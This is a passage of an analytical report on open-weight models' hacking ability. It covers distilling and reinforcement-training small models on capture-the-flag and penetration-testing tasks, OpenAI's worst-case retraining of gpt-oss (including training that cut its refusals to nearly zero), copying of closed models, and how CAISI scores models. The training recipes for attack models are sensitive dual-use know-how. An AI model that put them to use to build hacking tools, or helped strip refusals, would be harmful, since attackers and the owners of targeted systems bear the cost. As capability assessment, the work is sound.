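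Distilling R1 taught mathematics to small models very well, but a distilled R1 did badly in the one clear test on attack tasks. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1-0528. The model solved 3 of the 40 Cybench challenges, even though a challenge counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It solved 1 of the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench, a benchmark for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

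R1-0528 itself solved 10 Cybench challenges in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which had the same limit of 15 rounds. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the student seems to lack much of the teacher's ability as an agent. DeepSeek's training examples, like those in most early reasoning training, were mostly questions to answer in a single response, which probably explains the gap.

The detailed results support this explanation. The distilled model completed 30% of AutoPenBench's subtasks but only 3% of its tasks, so it could carry out many steps of an attack but rarely combine them into a complete attack. It also used 2.39 million tokens on Cybench, nearly four times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved twice as many challenges.

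### Teaching with hacking solutions

A student model should learn more about hacking from examples of hacking, but these are hard to collect. Organisers of capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions often shut down the target systems afterwards, so a teacher model can't attack them to produce examples. Thousands of write-ups remain, in which competitors explain how they solved a challenge.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 of these write-ups into training examples without running any of the original systems. One copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 acted as the competitor and received only the challenge. A second copy, which received the write-up and the flag, generated plausible computer output for each command and gave a small hint when the competitor got stuck. A filter kept the runs in which the competitor found the correct flag, the output looked realistic and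 the solution agreed with the write-up. This produced 9,464 runs short enough for training.

The same researchers then built 658 working challenges, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each runs in an isolated container, so a program can check whether an attack succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder solved 274 of the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two solutions for each so that easy challenges would not dominate, which left just 486 solutions for training.

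Both studies trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on 323 challenges: 91 at high-school level, 192 at university level and the 40 from Cybench. The table shows the percentage solved in one attempt.

| Model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 runs) | After CTF-Dojo (486 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |

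Cyber-Zero raised the largest model's total from 71 challenges to 108. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 120. A model that fits on a single high-end graphics card had come close to a closed model less than a year old, though other closed models were already much stronger on these tests. Most of the trained model's successes were on the easiest challenges. It solved 82% of the high-school challenges, 13.5% of the university ones and 7 of the 40 in Cybench.

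The student solved more challenges than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, which solved 98 with the same scaffold. This was possible because the runs used for training went beyond what DeepSeek-V3 could do unaided. The copy that simulated the computer gave hints from human solutions, and a filter removed failed runs. On Cybench, however, DeepSeek-V3 solved 11 challenges and the student solved 7, so the student still trailed its teacher on professional-level challenges.

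CTF-Dojo achieved almost the same result for the 32-billion-parameter model with about 5% as many runs. This makes a collection of working targets very valuable for training a hacking model. Zhuo and colleagues also automated rebuilding these targets, which can take an expert up to an hour per challenge. When they randomised details such as file locations and port numbers between attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges after four attempts at each, compared with 156 without this variation.

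Training on one kind of computer work did not automatically help with another. Zhuo and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The smaller one solved nothing because it no longer followed instructions. The larger one did worse than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Both improved greatly after Cyber-Zero training, so the earlier training had not permanently damaged them.

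Overlap between training and test data may inflate results like these. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that a model trained on competition write-ups may do better on tests from similar competitions because the format is familiar. It also describes an experiment that ran the same agent on old challenges and in live competitions, and found 71 cases in which the agent had recalled a flag from its training data.

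Zhuo and colleagues excluded the competitions their tests use, which removes the most obvious overlap. But CTF-Dojo's challenges come from pwn.college, the Arizona State University platform that also supplies CAISI's newer test set. A model trained on CTF-Dojo may therefore have been trained on part of a government test, and CAISI would need to know this to interpret the model's score.

### Practice and reinforcement learning

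Training a model to imitate experts does not always improve it. Kong and colleagues collected more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines and had a language model write down what the expert might have been thinking before each command. Training the R1-distilled model to predict this text did not raise its score on either benchmark, and its share of completed subtasks fell.

They then used the same walkthroughs for reinforcement learning. The model proposed several next steps and earned a higher reward the closer its command was to the expert's. In a second stage, it attacked live CTF exercises and received a large reward for finding the flag, small rewards for commands that worked, and penalties for commands that failed.

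| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AutoPenBench tasks solved (of 33) | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond DeepSeek's | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning in live exercises | 3 | 4 |
| Both reinforcement learning stages | 8 | 6 |

The fully trained model completed 33% of subtasks on AutoPenBench, up from 30%, but finished eight times as many tasks. Practice seems to have helped the model finish attacks more than it taught new techniques, though the comparison is rough because AutoPenBench doesn't credit steps on an unexpected route. The model also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench.

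Kong and colleagues' model beat GPT-4o by one task on AutoPenBench and tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench. They write that it matches top closed models, but the 15-round limit makes the tie weak evidence, and some of the closed models they compared it with dated from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the same month as *Pentest-R1*, solved 73.5% of Cybench in CAISI's tests.

Normann and colleagues obtained a much stronger result in 2026 by choosing a narrow skill, Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain full control of it. They generated practice machines with ten kinds of weakness and varied the names, passwords and file locations. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved these machines, and the researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 of DeepSeek's successful runs. They then trained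 Qwen3 4B further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for gaining control and a bonus for doing so efficiently.

The test had 12 scenarios, each run ten times with a limit of 20 rounds. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs, the imitating model in 79.2% and the final model in 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, succeeded every time. With a limit of five rounds, the small model succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.7, in 78.3% of runs against 66.7%, because it had learned to go straight to the likely weaknesses.

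These numbers are far higher than those for CTF challenges, partly because the task is much narrower. Ten of the 12 scenarios involved kinds of weakness that the model had practised on, although with different details. Normann and colleagues deliberately left one other kind out of training, and all eight of the final model's failures in 120 runs came from that scenario, so it must have succeeded there only twice in ten tries. Such a model is useful to an attacker who has already got in, but someone or something else has to handle the rest of the attack.

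Better examples are a likely reason that imitation helped so much here and not at all in *Pentest-R1*, though the cause is unclear. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the same tools and information that the student would later have, and the examples contained its own reasoning. For the walkthroughs in *Pentest-R1*, another model guessed the reasoning afterwards. Normann and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the answers in advance, which made its runs shorter and more often successful. But the best student learned from a teacher without the answers, using examples that included the teacher's full reasoning.

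Retraining a small model takes little computing power. Kong and colleagues used two graphics processors, and both teams used LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* unchanged and trains only a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and thin matrices 32 numbers wide, training sets about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

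The trained model is also cheap to run. Normann and colleagues estimate that each successful escalation costs about 83 times less than with Claude Opus 4.7, counting failed attempts, and that the savings cover the cost of training after about 700 successes. A defender who checks thousands of machines or a criminal group that breaks into them would reach that number.

Some small security models have impressive scores on tests that don't measure hacking directly. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.5% to 75.3% on a test of matching published flaws to the type of weakness behind them. This skill is useful to analysts, but the score is weak evidence of hacking ability, because R1 scored high on security questions and low on attacks.

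### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If outsiders can retrain a small model, they can retrain a large one as well. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cyber (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It assumed an attacker who had technical skill, a good system for reinforcement learning and several million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

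The first step, training gpt-oss to stop refusing, cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% with little damage to its other abilities. This made no difference on the cyber tests, because the original model had never refused any of them.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, giving it a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

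The training hardly helped. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better on any cyber test than o3, the closed model OpenAI had released in April 2025. No model, including o3, completed any of the ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also tried distillation, training gpt-oss to imitate successful runs from an internal forerunner of o3. In one version, gpt-oss first reworded the runs to sound more like its own output. Neither version improved the score. Having the model choose the best of several possible next commands added very little.

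Finally, they estimated how much repeated attempts would help. Because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, they replaced *k* with *k*^α in the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and fitted *p* and α to their results. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to 10 independent ones. With the fitted values, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider this feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches public source code for flaws, but a deterrent for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

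Training did not help gpt-oss, though it had helped the small Qwen models. Gpt-oss made mostly general errors. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled tools, gave up too soon or guessed the flag. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so there was little left for another 264 exercises to fix. The browser did not help either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%.

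OpenAI used the study in its decision to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in cyber. OpenAI reserves this label for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

The experiment is a better safety test than counting refusals because it examines what an attacker could build from the model, but "worst case" overstates it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and that the training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Outsiders have since assembled much larger sets than these 264 competition puzzles.

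Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open models R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 in biology, and concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. In cyber they compared it only with o3, so their study contains no evidence on whether gpt-oss was more useful for hacking than existing open models. CAISI's results suggest that it was, since gpt-oss beat every Chinese model of 2025 on Cybench.

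### Whether the result holds for the models of 2026

The study supports a claim about one model in August 2025. Its finding on cyber ranges no longer holds for open models in general, since Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated network in 2026. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace. They also cautioned against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models, because a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level even if no single step looks alarming.

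It is harder to say whether further training would still add so little. If the explanation above is right, that depends on how much relevant practice the developer has already given the model and on how much better the new material is. The best evidence that good material can still make a large difference comes from *Feyospace-v1*, in which Li, W and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on 164,269 runs that had passed automatic checks. Most of the runs came from security exercises, including almost 70,000 environments built from public records of real flaws.

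The improvement averaged 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on a collection of CTF challenges. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. A relative gain of 24% would lift a score of 50% to only 62%, while a gain of 24 percentage points would lift it to 74%. Their best model, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 63.24% on CyberGym and ranked tenth on the official list on 1 September 2026. A year earlier, GPT-5 had scored 22% in Wang and colleagues' tests. CyberGym also uses public flaws, so overlap with the training data is a risk, and it tests only whether a model can crash a program.

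Li and colleagues still achieved something unexpected given OpenAI's experiment, and with far fewer people. The starting models may explain part of the difference, since two of their three were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b and probably had more room to improve. But Li and colleagues also had more than 600 times as many training examples as Wallace and colleagues had challenges. OpenAI's result therefore gives no reassurance about a stronger model released in 2026. Its developer would have to repeat the experiment with training material as good as outsiders can now build.

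### Copying closed models

The teachers were open models in all the successful small-model studies from 2025 and in Normann and colleagues' work. A more worrying possibility for closed developers is that competitors use their models as teachers. A company could send a closed model many thousands of questions through its ordinary interface, save the answers and train an open model on them. People outside the developer's control would then have access to skill that the developer had kept behind monitoring and bans.

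OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of such distillation and suspected DeepSeek. During the peer review of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages, which may include text written by other AI systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

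Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show how much hacking skill passed from one model to another. The number of exchanges is a poor measure, because most could concern ordinary programming, and 486 good examples were enough to make a clear difference in CTF-Dojo. Measuring the transfer would require training the same model twice, with and without the closed model's answers, and comparing the results on attack tasks. Only DeepSeek and Moonshot have the data to do this for their own models.

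OpenAI came closest to such a measurement when it tried to teach gpt-oss with runs from o3's forerunner and found no transfer. The case was unusual because both models came from the same company, and gpt-oss had already had much of the training that an outsider would hope to obtain by copying. A weaker model might well have gained more, as the Qwen models did from DeepSeek-V3.

Li and colleagues say they used closed models as teachers despite the providers' restrictions. Their overall gain also reflects tens of thousands of new exercises, help from human experts and work on the open models themselves, so it does not measure how much the teachers contributed.

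Closed developers can make copying less effective by hiding their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Normann and colleagues found that training on full reasoning produced the best student model, which suggests that hiding it withholds something useful. But this protects only the closed model, because anyone can run DeepSeek's models privately and save all their reasoning. Each stronger open release therefore also gives small-model developers a better teacher.

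Restrictions on use have an uneven effect. Zhuo and colleagues avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in CTF-Dojo because of the rules against distillation, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder were good enough replacements. If the rules had been the main obstacle, the results should have been much worse.

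## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month estimate

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI published an evaluation of it on 1 May. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. That estimate combines results from five domains, only one of which is cyber, and the cyber result comes from part of a single test.

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1, but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes it as a preview version. DeepSeek has since released newer models. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) covers one from September, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, covers a later version of V4 Pro.

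DeepSeek used distillation to build V4 Pro, though in a different form from the one that produced the small R1 models. It first trained separate expert models for domains such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one student to combine their skills. The student wrote its own text, and at each position the training compared its probabilities for the next token with an expert's. The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every possible next token *v*:

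Σᵥ p_student(v) · log [p_student(v) / p_expert(v)]

The loss is zero when the student and the expert assign the same probabilities, and large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the expert rates as unlikely. Because the student generates the text, training also corrects it after its own mistakes. *DeepSeek-V4* does not include hacking among its example domains and contains no cyber benchmark.

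### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI used nine benchmarks from a suite it had committed to in advance. Two of them are not public. One is a set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning problems that the ARC Prize Foundation shares with only a few outside parties. The other is CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. The only cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public.

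The table shows each model's percentage score at its highest or near-highest reasoning setting. The last row is CAISI's combined score with its 95% confidence interval.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
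| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| All five | Combined score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 Pro's results varied widely by subject. It beat Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on cyber, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On cyber, it only tied with GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap closed model.

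### How item response theory produces one score

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams, where it can compare students who answered different questions. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

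A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 12% of the time when its ability is two units below.

Analysts cannot observe θ or δ directly, so they usually estimate them by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the record of which models solved which tasks most probable. Tasks that few models solve get high difficulty estimates, and models that solve many difficult tasks get high ability estimates. CAISI fitted its version to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks.

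The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, because results from other models help to estimate each task's difficulty. Once a model has an ability score, the formula predicts how it would do on tasks it never tried. CAISI used such predictions to estimate V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the 285 challenges. For example, if a model solves 30 of the 100 challenges it tries and the formula predicts 61 successes on the other 185, its estimated score is 91 out of 285, or 32%. These numbers are illustrative because CAISI did not publish the size of the subset.

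Two models are easiest to compare by their odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead corresponds to ten times the odds.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, and 61% where V4 Pro has 10%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the ratio of the odds could plausibly be from 11 to 18. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as high as V4 Pro's.

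None of the gaps in the table looks fourteenfold, partly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro's chances on three tasks were 1%, 50% and 99%, its average would be 50%. Multiplying the odds by 14 would raise the chances to about 12%, 93% and 99.9%, but the average to only 69%. The chance rises a lot on the middle task, but it can rise by at most one percentage point on the easy one.

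The fourteenfold figure is also a weak measure of hacking ability, because four-fifths of the weight belongs to other domains. CAISI did not publish a separate cyber scale until July. It then matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. The overall lag can therefore differ from the cyber lag by a couple of months.

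### From points to months

To convert score differences into time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date, then uses least squares to fit one straight line to the US frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. In its July account of the method, CAISI counts a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country, and starts the lines with OpenAI's o1. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or between one model and the other country's line.

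Suppose the American line has been rising by 50 points a month and stands at 1,200 when a Chinese model with 800 points appears. The line passed 800 eight months earlier, so the Chinese model is eight months behind. CAISI also gives a direct comparison, which is easier to check. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

How many points the frontier gains in a month depends on which models one compares. If GPT-5 also has about 800 points, the frontier gained roughly 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but nearly 60 a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in April. At either rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score is worth less than a month of progress. But the margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more.

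The lines also compare countries, so an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss counts on the American side. This report, however, is mainly about open and closed models.

### Two months or eight

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On a test of command-line work, V4 Pro scores 67.9%, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 65.4% but behind GPT-5.4 at 75.1%. Because those two closed models were about two months old, CAISI read DeepSeek's data as implying a gap of about two months.

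DeepSeek did not claim that itself. Its report says that V4 Pro trails the best closed models in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months and approaches Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in internal agent tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes this as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model felt further behind than DeepSeek reported. The dispute is therefore narrower than a choice between two and eight months.

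CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro does well on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and worse on several that DeepSeek left out, including the two non-public tests. One possible reason is that developers train for the public tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can easily raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic the tasks. This is much harder with a held-out test, whose tasks the developer has never seen.

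The type of task fits V4 Pro's results on CAISI's nine benchmarks better than whether a test was held out or missing from DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro is strong at mathematics and science questions with short answers, which resemble tests DeepSeek did report, and weaker at hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting whole programs. The other two factors explain only part of the pattern. Seven of the nine benchmarks do not appear in DeepSeek's main results, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of those seven. It also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that benchmark is public.

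DeepSeek had published no cyber results, so CAISI's findings do not show that it exaggerated the model's hacking ability. DeepSeek may have trained the model less on security tasks, in which case further training by others could raise the 32% score, as it did for the small Qwen models.

### Objections to CAISI's method

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes the large gap to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. If CAISI's weights apply to the nine benchmarks V4 Pro was tested on, these three account for half the total weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each have a fifth, as the only benchmarks for cyber and abstract reasoning, and PortBench would have a tenth, which is half of software's share.

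CAISI can reply that those tests also have the most room to separate strong models. In item response theory, a task's information about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of solving it. A task that the model solves half the time is therefore over six times as informative as one it solves 96% of the time. Scores on the three mathematics tests are close to the maximum, so these tests could hardly reveal an eight-month gap if one existed.

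Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard and that PortBench is private. The scoring objection is weak, since CAISI scored every model in the table the same way. The privacy objection is more serious and resembles Hartford's complaint about CAISI's private CVE-Bench tasks, though publishing PortBench would let developers train on it. CAISI's advance commitment prevents it from dropping tests whose results it dislikes, but it could still have chosen a suite that favors some models over others.

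Neither non-public test involves hacking, so the cyber result has a different weakness: it was estimated from a subset of challenges. In its July results, CAISI gives error margins of about 3 points for other models on CTF-Archive-Diamond but none for V4 Pro. If the subset had been 70 challenges chosen at random, the standard error from sampling alone would be about 5.6 points. The 39-point gap to GPT-5.5 would be much larger than that, while the 14-point gap to Opus 4.6 would be a little over two standard errors.

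The estimate also assumes that the ability V4 Pro showed on the attempted challenges carries over to the rest. That could be wrong if the subset had too many challenges of a kind V4 Pro is bad at. When CAISI later had only one cyber benchmark for Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI warned that the score had a larger confidence interval than other models' scores. The V4 Pro estimate deserves similar caution. UK AISI, which tested only cyber, found that on narrow tasks V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older, though it was weaker on simulated networks.

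A further problem is that CAISI's version gives each model a single ability score, θ. Two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same weighted number get the same score, even if one excels at mathematics and the other at hacking. BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2, instead estimates several abilities and which of them each task depends on. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* likewise gives each test-taker four abilities. V4 Pro's results support this approach, since a single ability score could not place it both ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind it in cyber. CAISI defends the single-ability version as simple and good at prediction.

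Brand and Lambert's broadest complaint is that CAISI ran every agent on the same basic scaffold software with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in richer products such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert make the same complaint about the index from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the gap since R1 at 3 to 7 months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also uses item response theory, but it fits a difficulty for each benchmark, while CAISI fits one for each task.

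Some evidence suggests that CAISI's set-up hurt V4 Pro more than its rivals. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro fell from 80.6% in DeepSeek's results to 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 80.8% to 79%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and budget. CAISI checked its copy of V4 Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, but that is a multiple-choice test, so the check could not detect a problem with how the model used tools.

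The token budget may be part of the explanation. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. An agent that used all 500 steps and reread 250,000 tokens at each would process 125 million input tokens. CAISI counts reread tokens at 2%, so rereading alone would use 2.5 million tokens of the budget, five times the limit for SWE-bench Verified and two and a half times the limit for the cyber test. Few runs are that long, but V4 Pro is designed for cheap rereading. At DeepSeek's prices, a reread token costs about 0.4% as much as an output token, so a dollar budget would have let V4 Pro work for longer.

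But better scaffolds would not necessarily favour the open models. Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models for their own products, and Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic's success with agents to the combination of model and software. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that V4 Pro does not depend on DeepSeek's internal frameworks, because it did well on two tests with many unfamiliar tools. If so, CAISI's scaffold should not have handicapped it much. Brand thinks the true gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

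### Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most tests

For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its combined score is 51 points lower than V4 Pro's, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the two models are roughly equal in ability.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. The overall result reverses CAISI's September 2025 finding that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

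| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Reread input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

At these prices, V4 Pro is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for long agent runs, in which most of the input is text the model has already read. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 19.5 million reread tokens would cost about $1.85 with V4 Pro and $2.74 with GPT-5.4 mini. For a task that mainly involves reading new material once, such as a large codebase, V4 Pro would cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini.

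CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Each model solved about a third of the challenges on the cyber test, so an attacker using either one would pay for roughly two failed attempts per success.

The prices are also for DeepSeek's own service, so they do not apply to an attacker who runs the weights privately. DeepSeek stores most of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters at four bits each, so the weights need at least 800 gigabytes of memory. That requires a server with several of the most expensive AI chips, and the cost of each task depends on how heavily the owner uses the server.

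## GLM-5.2 as tested by the US and UK governments

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, about two months after V4 Pro. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to Z.ai's page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the model has 744 billion parameters, less than half as many as V4 Pro, and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Z.ai built it for long tasks, and it can take in a million tokens at once.

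Claims about GLM-5.2's hacking skill came before any government results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on par with leading American models at investigating security issues and discovering vulnerabilities. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Z.ai might have illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment and had published no cyber results of its own.

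CAISI and AISI both published tests of GLM-5.2 in July. AISI found it was the strongest open model for hacking at the time, and CAISI found it probably was. Both placed it near Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But when AISI had it attack a simulated company network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

### CAISI's scores

CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. The table gives percentage scores with standard errors. CAISI's PortBench tests program rewriting, not hacking, but it helps in interpreting the network results below.

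| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 solved about 112 of the 285 capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 138 for Opus 4.8 and 201 for GPT-5.5. The claim that it was on par with the leading American models is closest to true for Opus 4.8 on these challenges, where the gap is a little over two standard errors.

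The claim does not hold for writing exploits. Assuming all 16 ExploitBench flags applied to every browser flaw, GLM-5.2 captured an average of 3.4 flags per flaw, Opus 4.8 captured 6.1 and Mythos Preview captured 9.2. The two lowest tiers contain five flags in total, so GLM-5.2 could have earned its whole score without gaining any control over the browser's memory. Mythos Preview must have escaped the browser's sandbox on at least some of the flaws to average more than nine flags.

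Security investigation and vulnerability discovery are also different skills from exploitation, so Graphistry and Semgrep may have measured a real skill that CAISI did not test. Strong scores can't establish the distillation claim. If it is true, much of the teachers' skill at writing exploits did not transfer, since GLM-5.2 captured little more than half as many flags as either teacher.

UK AISI and CAISI later reported an ExploitBench score of 24% for GLM-5.2, up from 21.4%, without explaining the change. The difference is nearly three times the standard error in the earlier report, which suggests that something other than chance, perhaps a change in the set-up, also affects the score. The increase is far too small to close the gap with Opus 4.8.

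### How CAISI arrived at Opus 4.6

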